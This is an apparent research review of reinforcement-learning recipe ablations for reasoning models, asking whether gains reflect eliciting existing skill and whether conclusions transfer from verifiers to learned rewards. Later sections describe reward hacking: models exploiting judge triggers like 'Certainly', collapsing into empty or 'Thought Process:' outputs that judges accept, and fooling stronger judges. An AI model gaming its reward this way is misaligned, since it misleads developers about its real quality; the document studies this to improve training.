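| *Tricks or Traps?* | Advantage scaling, clipping, loss weighting, overlong filtering | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, base and post-trained | Six sets, including AIME 2025; all older | Not stated in the set-up | Mostly differences between training curves | None in the stated design |
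| Zhu and colleagues | 15 data mixtures; mixed or staged order | A 107-million-parameter model trained from scratch | 4,800 generated stories; harder levels absent from pre-training | One | 3.7 to 7.2 points in the main comparisons | None |

These studies don't include a random-reward run for each recipe, so they can't show how much of the difference between two recipes depends on the reward identifying correct answers. But the missing control isn't evidence that the differences come from elicitation.

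### DAPO, technique by technique

The DAPO ablation has a clear design and a large total effect, raising the AIME 2024 score from 30% to 50%. Each score averages 960 answers, 32 for each of the 30 problems, so random variation in the answers gives the difference between two scores a 95% margin of error of at most about ±4.5 points. The gains from Clip-Higher (two points), soft overlong punishment (three) and token-level loss (one) are within that margin. Overlong filtering added six points and dynamic sampling eight, which random variation in the answers would not easily explain, although eight points is equivalent to solving 2.4 more of the 30 problems.

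The DAPO paper doesn't say how many times the team trained each version. It does warn that small changes in data or settings can grow into large differences in outcome during reinforcement learning, which is a good reason to repeat the runs.

AIME 2024 is also one of the benchmarks on which smaller Qwen2.5 models showed signs of contamination. Testing the six trained models on AIME 2025 would check whether the ranking holds on newer problems and would require no further training.

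The team rewrote its 17,000 training problems so that every answer is an integer, which a program can check reliably. An answer of 11 − 2√6, for instance, became 19, the sum of 11, 2 and 6. The reward should therefore have been accurate, but the differences between recipes may still have come from something other than training on an accurate reward.

**Overlong filtering.** Plain GRPO penalized every response that hit the length limit, even if its reasoning was sound, so the team attributes the benefit of filtering to less noise in the reward. If that is right, the six points came from better reward information. But the filter also removes a pressure to write short answers, and longer answers might bring out a habit of checking that the model already had. One could separate these explanations by setting the reward for each finished response by coin flip, with and without the filter. Any average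 difference in accuracy would then have to come from how length is treated.

The soft punishment has a similar ambiguity. It starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily up to 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1. This can teach the model to finish within the token limit without giving it any more information about which answers are right.

**Dynamic sampling.** The usual coin-flip control doesn't work for this technique, which removes prompts whose responses all receive the same reward. With a fair coin, all 16 responses receive the same reward for only about one prompt in 33,000, so the recipes with and without the filter would be almost identical. The control would therefore show no difference even if the filter brings out existing skill under ordinary rewards.

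A better control would keep the verifier's rewards but shuffle them among the 16 responses to each prompt. If four responses were right, four chosen at random would get the reward. Shuffling would not change the rewards for prompts with all answers right or all wrong, so the filter would remove the same kind of prompt as before. The number of rewards would still depend on how hard each prompt is, but correct responses would no longer be favoured. If the filter still added eight points, the gain would come from the choice of prompts and not from learning which responses were better.

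**Clip-Higher.** The team made 16 updates on each set of responses, so clipping could take effect. It is hard to predict whether Clip-Higher would help or hurt under random rewards. If clipping brings out skill by favouring likely tokens, as Shao and colleagues argue, loosening the upper limit should weaken that effect. But loosening it can also make output more varied, which can help a model that gets stuck in repetition. The two-point gain is too small to distinguish between these possibilities.

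**Token-level loss.** The team makes only a modest claim about the accuracy gain and emphasizes more stable training. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and another has 900. The original loss gives each response half the weight, while the token-level loss gives 10% to the short one and 90% to the long one. A long, repetitive answer therefore gets a stronger correction. If the base model tends to ramble, much of the benefit could come from learning to stop, which it can also learn from a reward for any readable answer.

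A random reward alone might not reveal elicitation in this model, because Shao and colleagues saw smaller general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improve under other spurious rewards but not under random ones. A control for DAPO should therefore also include a format reward. If the five techniques added nearly as much under the format reward as under the correctness reward, their ranking would be weak evidence of how well each one uses correct answers.

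The team also saw almost no checking or backtracking early in training but regular use of both later, and it describes these as new modes of reasoning that were absent at first. Liu and colleagues found the same behaviour in nearly all the base models they tested, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero. They did not test Qwen2.5-32B. Even so, a model may already be capable of a behaviour that seldom appears in the first few batches, so its later frequency doesn't show that training created it. Liu and colleagues also found that self-reflection in R1-Zero's answers was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

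The DAPO paper therefore gives good evidence that the complete recipe beats plain GRPO on this model and test. Its published runs cannot show whether the 20-point advantage depends on the reward distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. The claim that the algorithm would transfer readily to other tasks has the least support, because all the accuracy results come from mathematics.

### Speed, length and stability

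In a separate comparison, dynamic sampling reached the same accuracy in fewer steps. Replacing prompts that produce no update saves steps whether or not the training gain comes from elicitation.

The size of the speed-up depends on the model. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 responses contain no right answer, so the filter goes through almost seven such prompts for each one it keeps. If the success rate is 50%, it keeps nearly every prompt. DAPO found that the extra sampling hardly changed total training time, because the slowest responses largely determined how long each step took. The sampling might add more time in a training system that doesn't have to wait for the slowest response.

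A recipe that only speeds up training can also appear to improve final accuracy. Suppose that two recipes would both level off at 50%, but one gets there in half the steps. A comparison that stops early will give the faster recipe a higher score. Some of dynamic sampling's eight-point gain may come from faster training, which is useful but doesn't improve the final model.

In the paper's comparison with DeepSeek, DAPO scored 50% on AIME 2024 with half the training steps, against 47% for DeepSeek's run on the same base model. This comparison is harder to interpret because the two systems used different data and settings, and a step can require different amounts of generation. The result supports the system as a whole, but doesn't show which technique saved the steps.

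Liu and colleagues make a narrower, better protected efficiency claim. Their version of GRPO, Dr. GRPO, no longer divides each response's loss by its length or the rewards by the group's standard deviation. Dividing by length gives long wrong answers a smaller penalty per token. With an advantage of −1, a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets a penalty of 0.01 per token, but one of 1,000 tokens gets only 0.001, so training favours longer wrong answers over shorter ones.

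The other division gives extra weight to problems that are very easy or very hard for the model. In a group of eight with one right answer, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so dividing by it multiplies the differences from the mean by about three. In a group with four right answers, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the multiplier is two.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, plain GRPO kept making responses longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO did not. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on the test sets were also much shorter. The same difference in length appeared on a Llama model with extra mathematics pre-training, and five popular open-source training programs also contained the division by length. The derivation, the training curves and the results on the second model family all support the conclusion about length, regardless of what produced the accuracy.

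The claim that Dr. GRPO preserves accuracy is more open to doubt. A model that can gain most of its points by elicitation may reach the same score with two different losses, even if it learns less from the reward with one of them. Equal scores on Qwen2.5-1.5B therefore don't guarantee that Dr. GRPO's change to the loss is harmless on a task the base model can barely do.

Conclusions about stability need a similar distinction. DAPO showed that Clip-Higher kept entropy from collapsing. That result doesn't depend on an informative reward, since clipping changes entropy under random rewards too. But higher entropy doesn't reliably improve accuracy, so whether Clip-Higher improves reasoning remains open.

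### A data ablation that depends on the template

The second experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how elicitation can change an ablation's result. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with three templates: one from DeepSeek's R1, which asks for reasoning and an answer in separate tags, Qwen's own, and the bare question. Before training, the model's average score on five benchmarks was 7.9% with the R1 template, 24.2% with Qwen's and 33.1% with the bare question. After training on a suitable question set, it reached about 40% with all three.

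The gain was about 32, 16 or 7 points, depending on the template. Liu and colleagues conclude that an unsuitable template damages an ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds. They advise more caution about large reported gains.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" trains the same model on four question sets, ranging from 57,000 varied problems to 2,000 basic arithmetic exercises. With the R1 template, training on a narrow set gave a lower score than training on the broad one. With Qwen's template, the best final score came from training on GSM8K, whose school arithmetic is much easier than most of the test problems. A researcher who used only the R1 template would therefore recommend broad data, even though the results with Qwen's template could support recommending simple data.

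The GSM8K result fits elicitation well. School arithmetic contains little of the mathematics needed for competition problems, yet training on it nearly doubled the score. Liu and colleagues interpret this as reinforcing correct reasoning that the model already had. The R1 result is harder to interpret. The broad data may have taught the model mathematics, or it may have given the model enough varied practice to use the mathematics it already knew under an unfamiliar template. A format-reward run on the broad set would help distinguish these explanations.

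This experiment is valuable because it varies the template and the data together. Varying only the data would not have revealed the dependence on the template.

### Reruns within one model family

*Tricks or Traps?* addressed a different weakness of recipe ablations, the many differences between papers. For example, GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, while the Dr. GRPO paper advises against it. *Tricks or Traps?* used one framework and one basic algorithm, with 128 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. It compared two model sizes, base and post-trained versions, and easy, medium and hard training sets of 5,000 problems each.

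This design can show when a technique works. The team found that removing the standard deviation helps when nearly all the rewards in a group are alike, as on easy problems. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' explanation. The team also found that token-level loss helps base models but does little for post-trained ones.

The second result would be expected if token-level loss mainly corrects rambling, since post-training has usually corrected that already. But it would also be expected if post-trained models had less left to learn. In the team's baseline runs, further training raised their accuracy by only about two points, which left little room for recipes to differ. The comparison between base and post-trained models is therefore consistent with elicitation but doesn't establish it.

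The team also removed many true-or-false questions from the training data because a model can get them right with bad reasoning. Removing them makes the reward more informative. The paper lists GSM8K and "MATH-500-level1" as the sources of its easy training problems, but MATH-500 is also one of its test sets. "MATH-500-level1" may be a mistake for the easiest level of the larger MATH dataset. If it is literal, some test problems were also training problems.

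The paper's strongest accuracy claim is that two techniques, a modified advantage scaling and the token-level loss, beat both GRPO and DAPO on an average over six benchmarks. All four models belong to the Qwen3 family, and the average mixes tests that show signs of contamination in this family, such as MATH-500, with AIME 2025, which shows none. Reporting AIME 2025 separately would be an easy first check, though it has only 30 problems. The number of seeds also matters, because the shaded bands on the paper's baseline training curves show how much those curves oscillate, not how much repeated runs differ.

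Testing a second model family can show that a result doesn't carry over, even when it holds across several Qwen models. Shao and colleagues tested test-time reinforcement learning, a published method that trains on the test questions themselves and rewards the model's most common answer. Across ten models, it worked consistently on the Qwen models but often produced no gain on the others. This difference doesn't prove that the Qwen gains were elicitation, since the method could also fail on a weaker model because its most common answer is wrong.

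### A study with known pre-training

Zhu and colleagues avoided uncertainty about pre-training by creating all the data themselves. Their stories follow objects as people give, lend, break and repair them. For a deductive question, the model might have to work out who has a red ball after several exchanges. For an abductive question, it has to work out which event is missing from the story. Inductive and analogy questions use family relationships.

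The team controlled how many events affected the object and how many distracting events surrounded them. Pre-training covered up to four relevant events and the two simplest of six levels of distraction. The tests covered up to ten relevant events and all six levels. The model couldn't have memorized harder stories from the internet. It had also learned the answer format in pre-training, so a mismatched template couldn't inflate the gain.

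The main comparison gave each data mixture the same budget of 220,000 tasks. The mixture that covered both longer and more distracting stories scored 5.5 points higher than the one that extended only distraction and 7.2 points higher than the one that extended only length. At 128 attempts, its leads were 7.6 and 7.9 points, so it did more than make the model reliable at finding answers it could already find in 128 attempts. But part of the advantage is unsurprising, because that mixture included 36 of the 60 combinations of length and distraction in the test, while the others included 24 and 20.

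Elicitation can happen even in this controlled world. On analogy questions, the pre-trained model was right about 10% of the time on one attempt but found a correct solution about 65% of the time within 128 attempts. Almost every mixture raised single-attempt accuracy to about 85%, and further attempts then added almost nothing. Much of that gain came from more reliably producing answers the model could already find. Building new tasks removes contamination, but the model may still already have a skill that reinforcement learning can bring out.

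The team ran no random-reward control, but it did vary the content of the reward. Its standard reward gave 80% of the credit for a correct chain of reasoning and 20% for the answer, and gave no credit if the answer was wrong. When only the answer counted, abductive accuracy fell below its level before reinforcement learning. A 20% weight on the reasoning was enough to restore it. This is evidence that the reward's content mattered for abductive questions, which the mathematics ablations don't provide. It doesn't show how much of the difference between data mixtures depended on that content.

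The main weakness is that Zhu and colleagues trained each recipe only once, so their confidence intervals cover the choice of test questions but not chance variation between training runs. They warn against treating gaps of a few points as a reliable ranking. Changing the model architecture while keeping the recipe fixed moved scores by up to 7.3 points, about as much as changing the data mixture. They also tested models of up to about one billion parameters, but with only one mixture, so it is unknown whether the ranking holds for larger models.

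### When elicitation is the goal

The best defence of recipe ablations on Qwen models is that developers often want to bring out skill a model already has. Pre-training is expensive, so a model that has learned useful mathematics but seldom uses it well is an obvious one to improve. With Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 43.3% on AIME 2024 in 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Someone who needs a good small mathematics model can use that recipe without knowing how much of the gain came from existing skill.

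Elicitation may also be a normal part of reinforcement learning on any capable model. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely improved the original Llama-3.2-3B but improved it much more after extra pre-training on mathematics. On this view, Qwen's prior skill is a realistic starting point, and a recipe that can't use prior skill would be a poor choice. Requiring every ablation to use an unfamiliar task would exclude the situation many developers face, in which the model already has some skill at the task.

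Repeating DAPO's six versions with random rewards and again with format rewards would add 12 training runs on a 32B model, not counting extra seeds. A team with limited resources could test only the technique it plans to recommend most strongly. For DAPO, that would mean comparing runs with and without dynamic sampling under shuffled rewards.

This defence applies only to the same model and similar problems. It also means the recipe should be compared with simpler ways to bring out a skill. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, removing Qwen's template raised the average from 24.2% to 33.1% without any training. If reinforcement learning then reaches about 40%, its practical contribution is closer to 7 points than to 16, and that smaller gain should be enough to justify the training if the recipe is chosen for elicitation.

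## Carrying recipe conclusions over to learned rewards

Most recipe ablations use mathematics because a program can check the answers, but many tasks have no answer key. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, note that learned reward models and language-model judges extend feedback to tasks such as creative writing, but that their scores remain proxies for what the developer wants. A developer who takes a recipe from mathematics to such a task assumes that the recipe will keep its advantage when the reward changes.

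### How developers train a learned reward

The most common kind of learned reward is a preference model. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a language model with a single number as its output to score the chosen response above the rejected one. For a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, training minimizes the pairwise loss, which Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, give as

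$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)\right],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the loss is 0.20. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.70. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt would not change it. A score of 2.0 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. This suits GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean anyway.

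Other learned rewards work differently. A language-model judge writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, and it may or may not be given a reference answer. A process reward model scores each step of a solution.

If a verifier gives four wrong answers the same reward of 0, GRPO makes no update. A preference model might score those answers 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50. GRPO then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.007, which gives advantages of 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. A difference of one hundredth therefore produces an update as large as a difference between right and wrong answers would. This is useful partial credit if the answer that scored 0.51 was closer to a solution, but if it was only more polite, training makes the model more polite.

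The errors of a learned reward also tend to correlate with features of the response, such as length, tone or a stock opening. Reinforcement learning samples many responses and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so it can learn to exploit such a feature. The result is over-optimization, in which the learned score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses stalls or falls.

### The case for transfer

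Suppose recipe B beats recipe A by four points under coin-flip rewards, perhaps because it stops the model from rambling sooner. Replacing the coin flips with a preference model leaves the prompts, sampling and loss unchanged, so whatever produced the lead can still have an effect, and the lead may well persist on the same model and task.

A learned reward can also bring out skill a model already has. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with a copy of the same model as the judge and no reference answers, so the training had no outside information about which answers were right. The model's average score on five competitions still rose from 35.2% to 38.8%.

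One elicitation technique has also carried over from mathematics to a learned reward. Lv, Xie and colleagues (*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, 2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using 40 phrases such as "we know that", without checking its answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 reached 70.2% before the model's reasoning grew too long for the space allowed. They then trained the model on open-ended questions with a learned reward and added a small bonus for the same phrases when the learned score was low. The bonus applied only to the model's reasoning, and the judges of the finished model saw only its answers. Without the bonus, the model trained with a weak reward model trailed one trained with a much better reward model by 25 points of net win rate. The bonus cut that gap to 8 points. The test had only 200 questions, and the technique changed the reward itself, so the result is weaker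 evidence about choices such as clipping.

A recipe conclusion is less likely to carry over when the learned reward discourages the habit that the recipe strengthens. Correct rewards eventually made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write less Python, whereas random rewards made it write more. A preference model that gives lower scores to mathematics answers containing code could likewise cancel a recipe's advantage if that advantage came from writing code. Conclusions about effects that depend little on the content of responses, such as protection against exploding gradients, are safer to carry over.

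### The case against transfer

Models may have no latent skill at open-ended tasks comparable to the mathematics that Qwen models learn in pre-training. The evidence is mixed. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own responses to 1,000 chat prompts, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, rose from 37.5% to 43.9%, so it had some latent skill to bring out. But when Lv's team trained Qwen2.5-3B on open-ended questions with ordinary reward models, training collapsed. Even where latent skill exists, a recipe that brings out boxed answers well may not bring out clear advice as well.

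The more serious objection is that ablations with random or rule-based rewards barely test how a recipe behaves when a model can learn to produce bad responses that score highly. A random reward favours no kind of response, so its errors have no pattern for a model to learn. A rule-based verifier seldom accepts a wrong answer, so it leaves the model few errors to exploit.

The ranking of two recipes, A and B, could reverse under a learned reward. Suppose B beats A under random rewards because it strengthens the language model's common habits faster. If a preference model gives too much credit to one of those habits, a model trained with B will exploit that mistake sooner, so the same property that helped B in the ablation would make it the worse choice.

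### Independent errors

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of faulty verifiers and conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. They call an error random if, given whether the answer is correct, it is independent of the question and the response, and systematic if it depends on a property of the response, such as a keyword.

Independent errors have a simple theory. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If r* is the true reward, the average observed reward is

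$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^{+}+J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

Subtracting the group mean removes the constant ρ⁺ and leaves the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers, which has shrunk from 1 to J. If a fair coin sets the reward, J = 0. If J is negative, wrong answers receive higher rewards on average than right ones. The table applies the formula to error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected.

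| Checker | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0 | 10.4 | 0.90 |
| Language-model verifier on MATH-500 | 33.6 | 16.2 | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 2.0 | 39.2 | 0.59 |

The figures for AceMath come from tests with artificially corrupted wrong answers, which may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

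The theory predicts slower learning whenever J is positive, and code generation experiments by Rad and colleagues broadly agree. They also found that accepting wrong answers hurts more than rejecting right ones. At J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were rejected right answers and 14.6 when most were accepted wrong ones, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

In the best-known experiment with flipped rewards, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with Proximal Policy Optimization and no KL penalty. For a chosen share of the questions, they reversed the reward of every response. With 40% of questions reversed, J is 0.2, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. With 50% reversed, the model failed to learn.

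On these figures, the noisy run kept 95% of the clean run's gain. But the starting score of 5% is far too low for this model, which scored 67.6% without a chat template when Wu and colleagues tested it. Measured from 67.6%, clean rewards add 8.3 points and noisy rewards add 4.4, so the noisy run kept about 54% of the gain. This correction is rough because the two starting scores come from different evaluations, but much of the apparent robustness to noise may reflect the model's ability to learn to produce a readable answer despite noisy rewards.

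The failure at 50% fits Shao and colleagues' finding that random rewards did little for this model. Rewarding correct answers slightly more often than wrong ones seems to be enough to bring out its skill, but at 50% the reward is random and both are rewarded equally often.

Other results are reasons not to rely on J alone. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv's team reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, although J is 0.4 in that case and the theory predicts only a delay. The effect of errors also depends on whether they affect individual responses or whole groups. Lv and colleagues argue that flipping the rewards of individual responses hardly matters. Plesner and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi also report, found the opposite with code. Flipping 10% of individual responses lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping whole groups at rates of up to 15% lowered it by less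 than two.

### Errors that training can exploit

Egashira and colleagues planted systematic errors in a verifier for arithmetic problems. When it accepted any response that contained the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean verifier. When it accepted any response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger phrase that worked only half the time did not cause this kind of damage, because using it earned too little extra reward. The harm depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and on how often the model already produced it.

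The same flaw in a judge can be harmless on the benchmark where a team ran its ablation and destructive on the harder task where the team wants to use the recipe. Suppose that a judge accepts an empty response 60% of the time and otherwise makes no mistakes. On a hard task where the model solves 30% of problems, an empty response earns 0.3 more reward on average than an honest attempt. On an easier benchmark where the model solves 80%, an empty response earns 0.2 less.

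Over-optimization of learned rewards was well known before RLVR. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in their 2022 work on scaling laws that training against a learned proxy eventually over-optimizes it. Recent experiments with language-model judges show that this can happen abruptly. In one experiment reported by Gupta and Joshi, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty responses. In another, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. Training with a process reward model as the only reward lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on school arithmetic from 71% to 31%.

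Stronger judges don't remove the problem. When researchers replaced ordinary judges with ones that reason before scoring, the trained model learned to write responses that also fooled the more trusted judge kept for evaluation.

A good score on a fixed test set also doesn't show that a reward is safe to train on. Skywork-Reward-V2 was the best public preference model on one leaderboard, but using it as the reward raised Qwen3-1.7B's competition average by less than a point. With Athene-RM-8B, another preference model, the average fell from 35.2% to 29.8%. Aggarwal and colleagues got their best result from a judge trained on responses written by Qwen3-1.7B itself. Judges trained the same way on other models' responses gave results two to three points lower.

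A learned reward can distort recipe comparisons, because two recipes move a model towards different kinds of response and the reward may be more accurate for one kind than for the other. This is much less of a problem with a verifier if both models write their answers in formats it can read.

### Studies that change the reward source

No published study seems to have run two algorithmic recipes, such as GRPO with and without clipping, on the same problems under both a verifier and a preference model, though several come close.

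The framework in *Stop Summation* (2025) can train the same three Qwen2.5 models with a learned process reward, a verifiable reward or both. Lv and colleagues used almost the same settings for verifiable rewards in mathematics as for learned rewards, but they changed the task along with the reward.

Aggarwal and colleagues kept the task and the algorithm fixed. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on either 3,000 problems whose answers the rule-based program Math-Verify could check or 3,000 whose answers it could not check reliably. The table gives average accuracy on five competitions, which was 35.2% before training.

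| Reward | Sees the reference answer | Easy-to-check problems (%) | Hard-to-check problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | Yes | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| Skywork preference model | No | 37.3 | 36.0 |
| Trained 32B judge | No | 41.2 | 43.4 |
| Trained 32B judge | Yes | 40.9 | 43.2 |

The comparison holds most of the recipe fixed, but the training problems are part of the recipe too, and here their effect depends on the reward. The easy-to-check problems gave a score four points higher with Math-Verify, while the hard-to-check problems gave a score about two points higher with the judge that saw no answers. The preference model's small lead on easy-to-check problems came entirely from one of the five competitions. Because each setting has only one score, the two-point lead could be due to chance, but the judge's large lead over Math-Verify on hard-to-check problems is more convincing.

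A second experiment in the same paper produced a larger reversal. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base either on DeepScaleR, whose answers are mostly numbers, or on the Principia Collection, whose answers are objects such as equations and matrices. All three checkers compared answers with a reference, but two were language models. Before training, the model averaged 13.3% on mathematics and science tests.

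| Checker | DeepScaleR (%) | Principia Collection (%) | Lead of Principia (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.67 | 16.30 | −12.37 |
| general-verifier, a small trained checker | 29.93 | 9.54 | −20.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large language model | 30.45 | 31.80 | +1.35 |

In a data ablation with Math-Verify, the Principia Collection would have lost by 12 points, although it came out slightly ahead with the best checker. The likely reason is that a weak checker makes many mistakes on equations, since two equations can look different and mean the same thing. This is the most direct evidence that a recipe conclusion can fail to carry over when the source of the reward changes, but it concerns only data and doesn't show how a change to the loss would carry over.

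Corrections for noisy rewards come closest to an algorithmic example. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) estimate a checker's error rates and adjust the update to compensate. They tested the correction first on rewards flipped artificially at a known rate and then on the real errors of existing reward models, where it added up to 6.7 points on mathematics. Cai and colleagues tested another correction, which added about 11 points when they planted the errors but only 1.2 to 2.8 with real verifiers. Neither group tested its correction against an error that the model could exploit.

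### Six recipe choices

The upper clipping limit applies whatever produced the reward, so its effect on stability should carry over to learned rewards. In a short experiment with artificial noise, restoring clipping raised El Mansouri's noisy baseline by about six points. Clipping can also slow the spread of an exploit. If each set of rollouts multiplied the probability of the exploit's opening word by the upper limit, a word that started at 1% would pass 50% after 22 sets with a limit of 1.2, and after 16 with DAPO's looser limit of 1.28. Clip-Higher could therefore help a model find flaws in a preference model as well as explore under a verifier.

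Recipes for verified mathematics often drop the KL penalty, which may do no harm when the verifier is reliable. With a learned reward, the penalty keeps the model closer to the kind of responses that developers used to train the reward model. But it applies equally to exploits and improvements. In Li and Liu's formula, a wrong answer that the reward model mistakenly scores 1 gains as much probability as a correct one would.

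A strong KL penalty can also make independent errors more costly. El Mansouri and colleagues derive how the chance of success p on a question changes from one round of training to the next:

$$p_{k+1}=\left[1+\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\exp\left(-\frac{J}{\beta\sqrt{F_k(1-F_k)}}\right)\right]^{-1},\qquad F_k=\rho^{+}+J\,p_k$$

Here p₀ is the starting success rate and β is the strength of the penalty. The formula omits a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a question the model initially solves 20% of the time, with β = 1, success settles at about 68% with a perfect verifier and 45% with one that rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 20% of incorrect ones. With β = 0.1, both figures exceed 99.9%. Aggarwal and colleagues used a penalty of only 0.001, so in practice independent errors probably do harm mainly by slowing learning in runs of fixed length.

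Removing GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation may matter less or more with a learned reward than with a perfect verifier, depending on the type of reward. With a perfect verifier, the advantages of right and wrong answers differ by 2 when half the responses are right and by 3.3 when a tenth are. If the verifier instead misjudges right and wrong answers independently 20% of the time, the same derivation gives average differences of 1.2 and 1.4. The extra weight on hard problems nearly disappears, so removing the division, as Dr. GRPO does, should change less. With graded scores, the division can magnify trivial differences between responses, so removing it might change more.

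Removing equal-reward groups only helps if the reward produces ties. Graded scores almost never tie exactly, so DAPO's dynamic sampling would keep nearly every prompt, and there would be no obvious reason to expect a gain like the eight points it gave DAPO. A team could instead drop groups whose scores differ by less than some threshold, but that would be a new technique, and the threshold would need testing.

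Conclusions about length control carry over only partly. The effect of dividing the loss by response length doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so Liu and colleagues' result should hold. But a preference model can add its own bias toward longer responses. In one run by Aggarwal and colleagues, training against Athene-RM-8B raised a model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval by 3.4 points but its length-corrected rate by only 0.5. In the same model's non-thinking mode, most of the gain remained after the correction, so this bias doesn't always account for most of the gain.

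Conclusions about how long to train are the least likely to carry over. When researchers planted eight biases in a judge, models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps. An ablation that stops at step 100 would miss most of these failures, and the best stopping point under a verifier could come well after a learned reward has started to cause damage.

| Recipe choice | Expected carry-over | Main reason | Tested or inferred |
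|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Stability yes, accuracy uncertain | It limits updates under any reward but also changes how fast an exploit spreads | Tested briefly with artificial noise; otherwise inferred |
| KL penalty | A finding that it is unnecessary probably won't carry over | A learned reward may be less reliable far from its training data | Inferred |
| Division by group standard deviation | Unpredictable | It matters less with noisy binary rewards and perhaps more with graded ones | Inferred from the formulas |
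| Removal of equal-reward groups | Little | Graded scores seldom tie | Inferred |
| Length control | Effect of the loss term yes, final length no | A learned reward may prefer long responses | Inferred, with related evidence from AlpacaEval |
| Training duration | Poor | Longer training gives the model more time to find an exploit | Tested for single recipes under learned rewards, not for a comparison of recipes |

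### An experiment that would decide

A direct test would use two recipes to train models on the same mathematics problems with random, verifier and learned rewards, then score every finished model with the verifier. Clipping would be a good first difference to test between the recipes, because its effect under random rewards may be 20 points or close to zero.

The experiment needs one model that responds to random rewards and one that doesn't. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the obvious choice for the first. OLMo2-7B suits the second because, in Shao and colleagues' runs, it improved under correct rewards but hardly at all under spurious ones. The team should first confirm both behaviours in its own set-up.

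To build the learned reward, the team would sample each model's responses to a separate set of problems, pair right answers with wrong ones, and train a preference model with the pairwise loss. Both recipes would use the same frozen preference model. The test problems should be newer than the base models. The team should also measure the preference model's errors on each recipe's responses at the start and end of training, because one recipe's responses may drift further from those the preference model was trained on.

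The next table shows four invented outcomes for the responsive model. Each number is recipe B's lead over recipe A, in points on the verifier.

| Random | Verifier | Learned | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | B brings out existing skill, and the advantage carries over |
| 0 | 4 | 3 | B makes better use of information about correctness, and the learned reward supplies enough of it |
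| 0 | 4 | 0 | B's advantage needs the accuracy of a verifier |
| 4 | 4 | −6 | B may be exploiting the learned reward faster than A |

In the last case, B is over-optimizing if its learned score rises while its verified accuracy falls. If B's lead in the first row comes from elicitation, it should shrink or vanish on the unresponsive model under all three rewards.

A fourth reward would help explain why a lead disappears. The team could flip the verifier's results independently, at the error rates measured for the preference model. If B keeps its lead under these flips but loses it under the preference model, the cause must be the preference model's graded scores or its systematic errors, not the number of errors. Converting its scores to 1 and 0 would help show which.

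The change in B's lead from one reward to another is a difference between two differences. Measuring it takes about 16 seeds per setting if final scores vary between seeds by 2 points, so the basic design, with 12 settings, needs 192 runs. A smaller first experiment would use only the responsive model, with the verifier and the learned reward. It would take 64 runs and show whether B's lead changes between those two rewards.

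This experiment covers only mathematics, so it can't show whether the same recipe would bring out a model's skills on open-ended tasks. Testing that would require training models with both recipes on open-ended prompts, using a learned reward, and asking people to compare the responses, since no verifier could score them.
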